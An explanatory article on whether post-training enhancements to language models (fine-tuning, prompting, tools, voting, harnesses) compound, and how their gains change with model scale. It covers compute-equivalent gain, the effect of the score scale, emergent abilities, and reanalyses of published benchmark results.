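# Whether Post-Training Enhancements Compound and How Their Gains Change with Model Scale

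## What post-training enhancements are and what is disputed about them

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves what a language model can do after the first and usually most expensive phase of its training. Examples include further training on worked answers, better prompts, access to a calculator, and software that lets the model act as an agent. Developers usually combine several enhancements and carry many over from each model to its successor. Researchers disagree about how much enhancements improve a model when combined, and about whether the gain from each one changes as the underlying model gets stronger.

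### From pretraining to a working system

A language model starts out as a neural network with random numerical settings, called weights. During pretraining, developers feed the network a very large body of text, and a training program adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, this phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Model scale, meaning the size of the network and the amount of computation ("compute") used to train it, strongly affects what the model can do. But a model that has only been pretrained is awkward to use because it continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

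Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed post-training enhancements and sorted them into tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for further training. To begin with, it is enough to divide them into those that change the model's weights and those that don't.

Fine-tuning covers any method that changes a model's weights after pretraining. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses, both written by people; Davidson and colleagues count roughly 13,000 of these pairs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In preference tuning, raters compare several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that would rate highly. In reinforcement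 learning on checkable answers, a program replaces the raters. The model attempts a maths problem many times, the program compares each result with the known solution, and training makes the kind of output that led to correct results more likely. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The 13-billion-parameter model Orca, for instance, learned from explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (parameters are the weights, and their number is the usual measure of a model's size).

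The other enhancements act when someone uses the model. Prompting changes the input text: a user puts a few solved examples before the question, or asks the model to write out its steps before the answer, which is called chain of thought. With a tool such as a calculator, the model writes a sum in an agreed format, and software computes it and adds the result to the text. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages in documents such as a repair manual and adds them to the input. In repeated sampling with selection, the model answers the same problem, say, a hundred times, and a rule picks either the most common answer or the one that a separately trained "verifier" model scores highest. A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the loop in which an agent works. A programming harness lets the model open files, edit them and run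 the tests, then returns any error messages to the model so it can try again.

The division is not strict. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, needed fine-tuning before it could use its calculator and search engine. Chain of thought began as a prompting technique, but developers now train models to use it without being prompted. "Base model" is therefore a relative term for whatever model an enhancement starts from. That model may have had only pretraining, or it may be a finished chatbot that somebody connects to a search engine.

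According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came mostly from larger training runs. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes how the developers of the open model OLMoE raised its average score on their post-training tests from 35 to 48 between two versions while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

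### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a maths exam and ten extra points on a trivia quiz are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore expressed each improvement as the extra training compute that would have bought it, and called the result the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with a known amount of compute and record its score.
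2. Add the enhancement to that model and record the new score.
3. Estimate how much compute a model without the enhancement would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide that amount by the original one.

If the plain model scores 40 percent, the enhanced one scores 50 percent, and a plain model with five times the training compute also scores 50 percent, the gain is 5. This definition assumes that developers used the compute as efficiently as they could in each case. The gain also applies only to the test used to measure it. A calculator may help as much as five times the training compute on arithmetic and not help with French grammar, whereas five times the training compute tends to help with both.

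### What several enhancements yield together

Because each gain is a factor on training compute, the natural first guess is that combined gains multiply. Suppose a search tool has a gain of 5 and chain of thought has a gain of 3. With the tool, a model trained with compute *C* performs like a plain model trained with 5*C*. If chain of thought has a gain of 3 on any model, adding it raises the equivalent compute to 15*C*. Where scores rise by the same number of points with every doubling of compute, multiplying the compute factors is equivalent to adding the point gains, so "multiply" and "add" can describe the same result.

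The argument holds only if the factor of 3 applies at 5*C* as well as at *C*, and if chain of thought helps a small model with a search tool as much as it helps a larger model with the same score. There is little reason to expect the second condition to hold, because the two models may fail on different problems, and the gain from the next enhancement depends on which problems remain unsolved.

If a model gets 40 of 100 word problems wrong, a calculator alone might fix 15 of them, and majority voting, which picks the most common of many answers, might also fix 15 alone. Using both fixes 30 if those are different problems, but little more than 15 if the enhancements overlap by correcting the same arithmetic mistakes. Enhancements are complementary when one increases the gain from the other, so their combined gain can exceed the sum of their separate gains. For example, a calculator may be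 useless on some problems until chain of thought breaks them into sums. Enhancements can also interfere, as when long instructions for a tool take up space needed for examples in the prompt and the combination does worse than the better enhancement alone.

Real systems can show more than one of these patterns at once. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models wrote harnesses for other, often weaker, models. The best harnesses fixed many of the same easy errors but diverged on the harder cases, so most of the extra gain from merging two of them should come from the harder cases.

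Davidson and colleagues wrote that "one might naively expect" the gains from separate enhancements to multiply when combined, but they doubted this. Five enhancements with a gain of 5 each would have a combined gain of 3,125, and totals that large are hard to believe. They suspected diminishing returns when several techniques serve the same task, but too few studies had reported results for enhancements both alone and in combination to settle the question. A steady run of improvements does not settle it either, because new techniques often replace old ones, as when one agent design replaces another. The best score each year can rise in much the same way whether techniques are replaced or combined.

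Results from pretraining are a reason for caution about multiplying the gains from separate enhancements. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses a set of small changes to the standard network design. Their separate gains multiplied to a factor of 3.5, but all the changes together gave a factor of 1.3.

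### What one enhancement yields on a stronger base model

The gain from an enhancement may also depend on the scale of the model it is applied to. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, plots capability against the logarithm of training compute, with one line for models that use an innovation and one for models that don't. If the lines are parallel, the innovation is equivalent to multiplying training compute by the same factor at every scale. Much forecasting assumes this. If the upper line is steeper, the gain grows with compute, and if it is flatter, the gain shrinks.

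Post-training enhancements could plausibly help stronger models either more or less than weaker ones. Interconnects argues that post-training mostly draws out abilities that pretraining has left latent, and that bigger models can absorb more varied changes. On that view, an enhancement can improve a stronger base model more. But the gain might instead shrink, because a strong model already solves most of the problems that a weaker model would need a vote among a hundred answers to get right.

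A gain may also appear only once the base model crosses some threshold. Reinforcement learning is the clearest candidate, because it can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this on three small language models with artificial tasks that chain several elementary skills. Some versions of the models performed every elementary skill reliably but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of teaching on how to combine the skills, reinforcement learning brought substantial gains. The threshold in these experiments depended on what the model could already do, for which size is at best a proxy.

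Davidson and colleagues, who introduced the measure in a 2023 survey, noted that larger models often benefit more from enhancements, with chain of thought as their main example. But they measured each enhancement at only one scale and wrote that it was unclear how the gains change with training compute. They also left open whether enhancements compound. How the gains change with scale is still unsettled for much of post-training. Forethought considers it rather likely that the gains from reinforcement learning on checkable answers grow strongly with scale, but knows of no study that traces them as a function of compute, as researchers have done for pretraining.

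### Why the answers matter

Forecasters often add up progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner counts them for compute and algorithms and expects further gains from "unhobbling", the step from chatbot to agent. Such sums are too high if the gains overlap. Two enhancements worth a factor of 10 each make two orders of magnitude if they multiply, but if together they are worth only a factor of 15, the sum is about 0.8 orders of magnitude too high.

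Dependence on scale can distort a forecast even more. For pretraining, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress to a few innovations whose benefit grows with compute. According to Forethought's account of the figures, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. If the gains from post-training enhancements also grow with compute, a laboratory that automates its research but cannot get more chips will progress more slowly than past trends suggest. It could progress further if those gains hold at any scale.

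Safety evaluators face a related problem because other people will improve a model after it has been tested. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the capability level that causes concern. AI developers have tried to write this into policy. Anthropic's 2024 rules, as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required a full reassessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". A 2025 version called for judging whether a model would stay below the danger thresholds, in Anthropic's words, "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The company has since rewritten the policy.

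How large such a buffer must be depends on whether enhancements compound and how their gains change with model scale. If next year's enhancements multiply, the buffer has to cover their product; if they overlap heavily, it may only need to cover slightly more than the largest one. A buffer based on last year's model will be too small if gains rise with scale. The problem is worse when an enhancement works only above a certain scale, because tests on smaller models would show no gain at all. An undersized buffer is hardest to correct once the weights are public or stolen, because outsiders can keep adding enhancements to a model that its developer can no longer withdraw. Lifland, Becker and Campos examine this situation in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They tried to estimate the growing total gain, found the data insufficient, and named experiments on how well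 enhancements combine as a priority.

Enhancements also affect who can reach a given capability. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training, so many more people can afford to enhance a model than to train one. Several legal regimes nevertheless identify powerful models by training compute alone. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that these rules attach no duties to the compute used when a model runs, and suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once may take only 10^24 with repeated sampling or longer reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, but that figure combines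 post-training enhancements with better pretraining. Enhancements themselves help small developers catch up if they improve weak models most, but widen the gap if they improve strong models most.

### How researchers study the two questions

The evidence comes from five kinds of study. Some researchers recompute gains from published scores, which takes few resources but limits them to the combinations that the original papers tried. Others build a system from several components and switch these on and off, alone and together, which is the direct way to detect overlap. To measure the effect of scale, researchers apply one technique to models of many sizes, ideally from a single family so that little else varies. Those who study agents more often run every model in every harness. Others test whether a technique that helped an older generation of models still helps the newest, although successive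 generations differ in much besides capability.

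## How the choice of score scale changes the answer

Every study of enhancements compares gains, and the size of a gain depends on the score scale used to measure it. The scale may be percentage points, the share of errors removed, log-odds or equivalent training compute. The choice of scale can determine whether an enhancement seems to help strong models more than weak ones, and whether two enhancements seem to overlap.

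### One enhancement on three scales

Suppose an enhancement raises a weak model from 20 to 40 percent on a test and a strong model from 80 to 90 percent.

| Score scale | Weak model, 20% to 40% | Strong model, 80% to 90% | Apparent effect of model strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 10 | gain halves |
| Share of errors removed | 25% | 50% | gain doubles |
| Log-odds | 0.98 | 0.81 | gain nearly constant |

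The enhancement removes 20 of the weak model's 80 errors per 100 problems, or a quarter. It removes half of the strong model's 20 errors. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The enhancement raises that ratio from 0.25 to 0.67 for the weak model, a factor of 2.67, and from 4 to 9 for the strong one, a factor of 2.25. Log-odds therefore rise by 0.98 for the weak model and 0.81 for the strong one.

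All three rows are correct, and which one matters depends on the purpose. A company that earns a fixed sum per finished task should look at points. If an agent has to complete many tasks in a row, the error rate matters more. The strong model goes from an average of one failure every 5 tasks to one every 10, while the weak model goes only from one every 1.25 to one every 1.67. Log-odds suit someone who wants a scale with no upper or lower limit, on which a step from 20 to 40 percent is as large as one from 60 to 80.

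Scores near 0 or 100 percent distort comparisons. A model at 95 percent can gain at most 5 points from any enhancement, which is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect occurs when a model fails nearly everything, because an enhancement can then improve its work considerably without producing another correct answer. Changing the scale fixes neither problem. When only five errors remain, one lucky answer cuts the error count by 20 percent, and log-odds become infinite at 0 and 100 percent.

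### Two enhancements together

The same difficulty affects combinations. Take a model that scores 20 percent, and suppose enhancement A alone brings it to 40 percent and enhancement B alone also brings it to 40. There are at least four ways to predict the score with both:

- **Adding points gives 60 percent.** This is right if A and B fix entirely different problems.
- **Multiplying error rates gives 55 percent.** Each enhancement leaves three quarters of the errors, and 80 × 0.75 × 0.75 is 45. This fits two enhancements that fix problems independently, so that some fixes coincide by chance.
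- **Adding log-odds gives 64 percent.** Each enhancement multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.67.
- **Multiplying accuracies gives 80 percent.** Each enhancement doubles the score. This could happen on a task with two stages, such as finding a file and then editing it, if A doubles the success rate at one stage and B doubles it at the other.

Now suppose the model scores 60 percent with both enhancements. Adding percentage points shows no interaction, multiplying accuracies shows heavy overlap, and adding log-odds shows slight overlap. Multiplying error rates shows that the enhancements are complementary, because 60 percent is higher than the 55 percent expected if they fixed errors independently.

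Results for individual problems can resolve some of this. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 test problems, and enhancements A and B each fix 20 more, 10 of which are the same. Together, the problems solved by the original model or with either enhancement alone would give a score of 50 percent. If the combination scores 60 percent, it must solve at least 10 problems that neither enhancement could solve alone. The combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains only because these newly solved problems offset the overlap.

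### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Psychologists encountered this problem decades before the first large language models. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, discussed a hypothetical memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. The probability of a correct answer falls further in the second condition. Whether people also forget faster there depends on how that probability relates to the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew four curves that could link the two. With two of the curves, people still forgot faster in the second condition. With the third, they forgot equally fast in both, and with the fourth, they forgot faster in the first. Benchmark accuracy is similarly related to a model's underlying ability, in that more ability should mean a higher score, but nobody knows the shape of the curve.

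An interaction is removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes it disappear. In a comparison of two model sizes, with and without an enhancement, only crossovers are not removable, because they depend on the order of the scores. For example, the enhancement may help the large model and harm the small one, or the large model may lead without the enhancement and trail with it. If the enhancement helps both models and the large one leads both with and without it, any difference between their gains is removable.

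*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) classifies an algorithm as compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at a baseline level of compute but helps a lot at a higher level. A change from harm to benefit is a crossover, but a different score scale can remove the difference between a small benefit and a large one, so in that case the label could depend on the metric.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Going from 40 to 50 kilometres per hour saves 30 minutes, but the same increase in speed from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. They also discuss borderline cases, in which one condition shows no effect. Such a pattern would be nonremovable if the effect were exactly zero, but a test that is too hard or too easy can hide a small effect. This warning applies to reports that an enhancement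 does nothing for small models and a lot for large ones, if the small models score near zero.

Researchers often overlook the distinction between interactions that a change of scale can remove and those it can't. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified the 66 significant two-by-two interactions that the journal *Psychology and Aging* published in 2008, and only four were clearly nonremovable. AI benchmarks are at least as susceptible to this problem, because most have yes-or-no outcomes and bounded scales with floors and ceilings. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a later paper on the problem, lists both features among the situations in which interactions appear or disappear depending on the scale.

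A larger experiment can detect some nonremovable interactions even when there is no crossover. The numbers below come from one of Loftus's examples, with models and enhancements in place of his abstract factors.

| | Plain | With tools | With tools and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Medium model | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Small model | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Larger models lead in every column and enhancements help in every row. The large model with tools beats the medium model with tools and voting, 70 to 65, and the plain medium model beats the small model with tools, 45 to 35. If there were a scale on which each score was the sum of a model's contribution and an enhancement's contribution, adding these two inequalities and canceling the shared terms would show that the plain large model beats the small model with tools and voting. It loses, 50 to 55, so no such scale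 exists. This test, called double cancellation, needs at least three models and three levels of enhancement. It can also miss non-additive effects. For example, the data would pass if the small model scored 40 percent with tools and voting.

A difference between gains can matter even if changing the score scale removes it. To anyone who counts finished tasks, a 20-point gain is worth more than a 10-point gain. But if gains in points shrink with model size, it doesn't follow that stronger models benefit less on every scale.

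### Sudden jumps that come from the metric

The same reasoning lies behind a dispute about "emergent abilities", which small models appear to lack and larger ones appear to acquire abruptly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that these jumps arise from the researcher's choice of metric. In addition problems, for example, most scoring gives a model no credit unless the whole answer is correct. According to Quanta Magazine, the three researchers instead measured how much of the sequence of digits was right, and found that performance improved gradually with model size.

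If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a whole five-digit answer right with probability *p*^5. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers jumps from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. If an enhancement raises *p* by 0.1 for every model, a weak model that goes from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 5 points on whole answers, and a strong one that goes from 0.8 to 0.9 gains 26. The gain seems to grow with model scale, although the effect on each digit is constant. Agent tasks that fail after one wrong step have the same structure.

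A pass mark can have a stronger effect. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a hidden score rises smoothly with model scale *s*, as *a* log *s* + *b*, but the test records only whether the score exceeds a threshold, so the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. An enhancement that added the same amount to every model's hidden score would change the recorded result only for models just below the threshold and would look useless for the rest.

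Several replies dispute how much this explanation accounts for. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to tasks that still show discontinuities under other metrics, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script. It also objects to the criterion Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent from four models of increasing size would give an emergence score of 8.5, below the cut-off, though most people would call the last step a jump.

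*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a more direct test. The researchers scored models at intermediate stages of training on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, they recorded two continuous measures: the probability each model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three measures began to improve only after the pretraining loss, the model's error at predicting text, fell below a certain level.

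In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models on addition repeatedly, changing only the random seed that sets a run's starting point. The results fell into two clusters whether they were scored by exact matching or by a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single piece of the answer. So some abrupt differences between models are real, and the random seed can determine which cluster a model falls into.

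These results show that not every jump is an illusion, but the original warning still holds because a jump in exact-match accuracy is weak evidence of a threshold in ability. A claim that an enhancement starts to work at a particular model size is much stronger if partial credit or the probability of the correct answer shows the same threshold.

### Where compute-equivalent gain breaks down

Compute-equivalent gain avoids part of the scale problem. Two models that tie in percentage points also tie in log-odds, so the compute a baseline model needs to match the enhanced one is the same on any score scale. That amount still depends on how quickly the baseline improves with compute.

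*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates capability to the logarithm of training compute by a straight line with slope *k*. If *k* is the number of points the score rises for each tenfold increase in compute, an enhancement worth *g* points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(*g*/*k*). A 10-point improvement is therefore equivalent to 10 times as much compute when *k* is 10, and 100,000 times as much when *k* is 2. As *k* approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, and when *k* is zero, no amount of extra compute can match the enhancement.

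Davidson and colleagues warned that a high value may mean only that extra compute does little on that test. The highest estimates in their survey, such as those above 2,000 for the maths model Minerva, may partly reflect this. Another of their estimates was too low. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, a model with 175 billion parameters did worse than one with 52 billion, so the baseline sloped downwards and a better score corresponded to a smaller model. The formula therefore gave chain of thought a gain of 0.05, as if using it were like discarding 95 percent of the training compute, when it actually raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. They called this estimate meaningless. They also considered the comparison inappropriate for agent tasks that no bare model can perform, and suggested comparing one agent design with another.

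A second difficulty is that the gain has two reasonable definitions. Davidson and colleagues measure how much more compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced one. They note that one could equally measure how much less compute an enhanced model would need to match the plain one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* use the second definition for training methods.

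The two definitions agree if the enhancement raises the line without changing its slope. Suppose the slope also changes: a plain model scores 20 percent at compute *C* and improves by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, while an enhanced model scores 30 percent at *C* and improves by 15. At 10*C*, the plain model scores 30 percent and the enhanced model scores 45. The plain model needs about 316*C* to reach 45 percent, compared with 10*C* for the enhanced model, so the first definition gives about a 32-fold gain. The enhanced model needs only *C* to reach 30 percent, compared with 10*C* for the plain model, so the second gives a 10-fold gain.

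The two definitions give different answers because they divide the same gain by different slopes. At 10*C* the enhancement adds 15 points. The first definition divides this by the slope of the plain line, which gives 1.5 factors of ten, and the second divides it by the slope of the enhanced line, which gives one. The first definition gives the larger number when the gain grows with model scale, because the enhanced line is then steeper, and the smaller number when the gain shrinks. If the plain line is flat, the first definition can't be used, but the second may still work if someone has tested the enhancement on smaller models.

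Even with one definition, the result depends on which points on the curves are compared. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The result also depends on the baseline. The paper considers a series of increasingly large Transformers with one further improvement, which is that the network is divided into specialised parts. Their gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. Similarly, an enhancement's gain could seem to grow with model scale when the baseline is a bare model, but seem constant when the baseline is last year's harness.

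### A trend that depended on the estimator

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, show how several of these distortions can arise in one experiment. They paired five harnesses with four small open models, from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, on 18 tasks that required the agent to produce files. A program scored the files from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Mingbird, a harness that Wang and Huang built themselves, had the highest average score with every model. They then measured in four ways whether the choice of harness matters more or less as models grow, using the 15 tasks with complete results.

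| Model size (parameters) | Best minus worst harness | The same without mini-swe-agent | Mingbird minus goose | Mingbird minus best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.653 | 0.533 | 0.523 | 0.461 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.601 | 0.286 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.482 | −0.061 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.782 | 0.318 | 0.262 | 0.071 |

In the first column of scores, harnesses appear to matter more for larger models, but this is due to a floor effect in one harness, mini-swe-agent. It requires every reply to contain a command in a fixed format, and most of its runs with three of the four models ended because the model kept breaking that rule. Its score stayed low while the best harness's score rose, so the gap between them widened. Without mini-swe-agent, the fitted trend across the four sizes is almost exactly zero.

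The last two columns suggest the opposite, that Mingbird's advantage declines. This is partly a ceiling effect, because with the largest model, Mingbird and the harness goose both scored perfectly on 6 of the 15 tasks. Mingbird led goose by 0.262 across all 15 tasks but by 0.436 on the other nine, which is not far below its lead with the smallest model. The comparison with the best rival has another flaw, because the rival changes from goose to a harness called pi, which improved much faster than Mingbird and had far more room to improve.

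The peak at 3.7 billion parameters comes from a change of model family. The model at that size is a Granite from IBM, while the other three are Qwen3.5 models. The OpenCode harness scored zero with the Granite model, which widened the range at that size only.

Whether Mingbird's lead over pi shrinks with a larger model also depends on the score scale. On all usable tasks, pi averaged 0.172 and Mingbird 0.664 with the smallest model. With the largest model, they averaged 0.893 and 0.968. Mingbird's lead therefore fell from 0.49 to 0.075 in raw score and from 2.25 to 1.29 in log-odds, but it rose from 59 to 70 percent as a share of the points pi missed.

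The way runs that hit the time limit are scored can also create a trend. In a side experiment, Wang and Huang ran four compressed versions of the Granite model from its publisher, each with a different numerical precision. Mingbird's lead over pi grew with precision when timed-out runs scored zero. After they instead graded the files those runs had left behind, the lead at the second-highest precision dropped from 0.329 to 0.023 and the trend disappeared.

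Wang and Huang concluded that they could not tell from their data whether harnesses matter more or less for larger models, and other harness studies have reached conflicting results on this question. Their experiment does show that the harness made a large difference at every model size they tested.

### What a sound test needs

Wang and Huang list three requirements that their own experiment did not meet. No harness in the comparison should score at the floor, the tasks should remain difficult for the strongest model, and every size should include at least two model families unless the trend covers only one family. Researchers should also choose the rival in advance. Wang and Huang did this for goose, so the goose column is more trustworthy than the best-rival column.

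Most studies have too few tasks and repeated runs, given how noisy the scores are. With 18 tasks, Wang and Huang could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 to 0.39 or more, and a harness's average score changed by as much as 0.23 when they repeated an identical set-up. A change in the gain between two model sizes is even harder to detect, because it is a difference between two noisy differences.

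Researchers should choose a score scale that suits the purpose of the study, and do so before they see the results. They should publish the plain and enhanced scores for every model so that readers can convert them to other scales. For a pair of enhancements, that means four scores (neither, each alone, and both), preferably with results for each problem. A trend that holds in points, share of errors removed and log-odds deserves more confidence than one that appears on a single scale. For example, if an enhancement takes a weak model from 20 to 25 percent and a strong one from 50 to 70, the strong model gains more on all three. Another scale could still make the two gains equal, but few people would have a reason to use it.

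Estimating compute-equivalent gain requires scores from several model sizes, with and without the enhancement, over a range where the baseline score clearly rises. A study that reports this gain should specify which definition it uses and the compute level at which the gain applies.

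## Estimates from published results

The cheapest way to study enhancements is to reuse published scores. Davidson and colleagues did this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, the 2023 survey that introduced compute-equivalent gain, and ran no experiments. For each enhancement, they looked for a small model that had it and outscored a larger model that didn't. For example, if the larger model had taken nine times as much compute to train, the compute-equivalent gain was at least 9. If they found no such pair but the model without the enhancement came in at least three sizes, they could fit a straight line to its scores against the logarithm of compute and extend the line to the enhanced score.

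Most of the techniques had estimated gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. For example, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 sampled 100 solutions to each maths problem and submitted the one that a verifier rated highest. It beat a 175-billion-parameter version without the verifier, which implies a gain of more than 26. The gain from a single technique varied widely between tests. Toolformer's tools produced a gain of more than 20 on maths and factual questions but none on translation, although one of the tools was a translator.

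The gain also depended on the choice of models. Chain of thought had a gain of about 9 on several tests with PaLM, a family of Google models. With a different family and a less mathematical set of tests, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight tests. Part of the reason is that the largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, so it scored lower than a model trained with that much compute could have.

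Linear trends are a weak basis for estimating task scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task scores change as pretraining loss falls. They found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases, and small changes to the experimental setting could completely change the trend.

### Combined gains in WebGPT and InstructGPT

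The highest values in the survey came from systems that combined enhancements. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to answer questions with a web browser, had a gain of 13 from the browser training. With best-of-n, which submits whichever of several answers a reward model rates highest, the reported gain was 220. The ratio of these figures, about 17, doesn't isolate the effect of best-of-n because they come from different tests. The 13 measures the benefit of eight times as many browsing demonstrations on a set of long-form questions, and the 220 comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

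Davidson and colleagues calculated InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 by multiplying the gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Compared with prompting, fine-tuning improved human ratings by more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and reinforcement learning added the equivalent of more than a further 130-fold increase. In a footnote to the same estimate, they instead multiply 4 by 130 to get 520. The largest model in the comparison was about 130 times the size of the smallest, so nobody observed a plain model 3,900 times larger. The reinforcement learning also trained the model to please raters, which is what the test measured. The combined gain was equivalent to more than a 130-fold increase in size on three standard language tests, but there was no gain on many others.

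### Minerva and majority voting

Minerva's results can be examined more closely because its developers published scores with and without voting. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned PaLM on scientific papers and web pages with the mathematical notation intact, then added majority voting over many sampled solutions. Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gains below with straight lines, using the 8-billion-parameter model for the two harder tests and the 62-billion-parameter model for the other two.

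| Test | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain with voting as well | Factor added by voting | Points added by voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 | 11.3 |
| OCWCourses (university science) | 67 | 2,400 | 36 | 4.8 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 16.1 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple choice) | 5 | 12 | 2.4 | 9.6 |

Voting added the most points on GSM8K, where its factor is smallest. The factors differ mainly because plain PaLM improved with scale much faster on some benchmarks than on others. Between 8 and 540 billion parameters, its score rose from 4.1 to 56.5 percent on GSM8K but only from 1.5 to 8.8 percent on MATH. The nearly flat baseline on MATH inflates the factor there.

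The figure of 1.2 million is based on three plain models whose training compute spans a factor of 67. It implies that a plain PaLM would need about 18,000 times the compute of the largest one to get a quarter of the MATH problems right. Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausibly high and suspected that the straight-line fit was the cause. PaLM's scores on MATH are near the bottom of the range, where progress often speeds up before it levels off. If the log-odds rise in a straight line instead, the same three scores give a gain of roughly 200 for fine-tuning and 1,000 for fine-tuning with voting, so voting adds a factor of about 5 instead of 700.

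The GSM8K estimate, by contrast, is too low. Minerva with 62 billion parameters and voting scored 68.5 percent, while the plain 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 56.5 percent with nine times the compute. By the survey's own rule, the gain must therefore be at least 9, and a straight line through the PaLM scores puts it at about 20. With a gain of 20, voting contributes a factor of 3.6 rather than 1.2.

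None of these factors shows whether fine-tuning and voting overlap, because the table has no entry for voting alone. For the largest model on GSM8K, however, Lewkowycz and colleagues quote a score for PaLM with voting from earlier work, which completes the set of four:

| 540 billion parameters, GSM8K | One answer | Vote among 40 answers |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Minerva | 58.8% | 78.5% |

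Fine-tuning alone added 2.3 points and voting alone added 17.9, while both together added 22.0, slightly more than the sum. The combined result is also higher than adding log-odds, multiplying error rates or multiplying accuracies would predict. The excess is small enough to be noise, and fine-tuning had little effect at this model size, so this is weak evidence that the two methods complement each other, but there is no sign that their gains overlap.

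In the same scores, the gain from voting grew from the smallest Minerva model to the largest, from 11.3 to 16.7 points on MATH and from 12.2 to 19.7 points on GSM8K, even though the largest model drew fewer samples. In log-odds, the gain hardly changed on MATH, from 0.73 to 0.69, but rose from 0.72 to 0.94 on GSM8K.

### AlphaCode's six steps

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, generates many candidate programs, discards those that fail the example tests and submits ten of the rest. Its developers added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion parameters. These are the results with 1,000 candidates per problem:

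| Technique added | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | |
| Masked-language-modelling loss | 6.6% | −0.1 |
| Tempering | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Tags and ratings | 6.8% | −0.9 |
| Value conditioning | 10.6% | +3.8 |
| GOLD, a training method | 12.4% | +1.8 |
| Clustering of similar programs | 12.2% | −0.2 |

Value conditioning and GOLD account for the whole rise in the score, and three of the six steps lowered it slightly. The number of enhancements applied can therefore be much larger than the number that improve the score.

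The gain attributed to each technique also depends on the order in which the techniques are added. If two techniques fix the same failures, the first one added will appear to produce the whole gain. Adding tags and ratings made the result 0.9 points worse here, but they might have helped if they had come first, or value conditioning might not have worked without them. The table covers seven of the 64 possible combinations of the six techniques.

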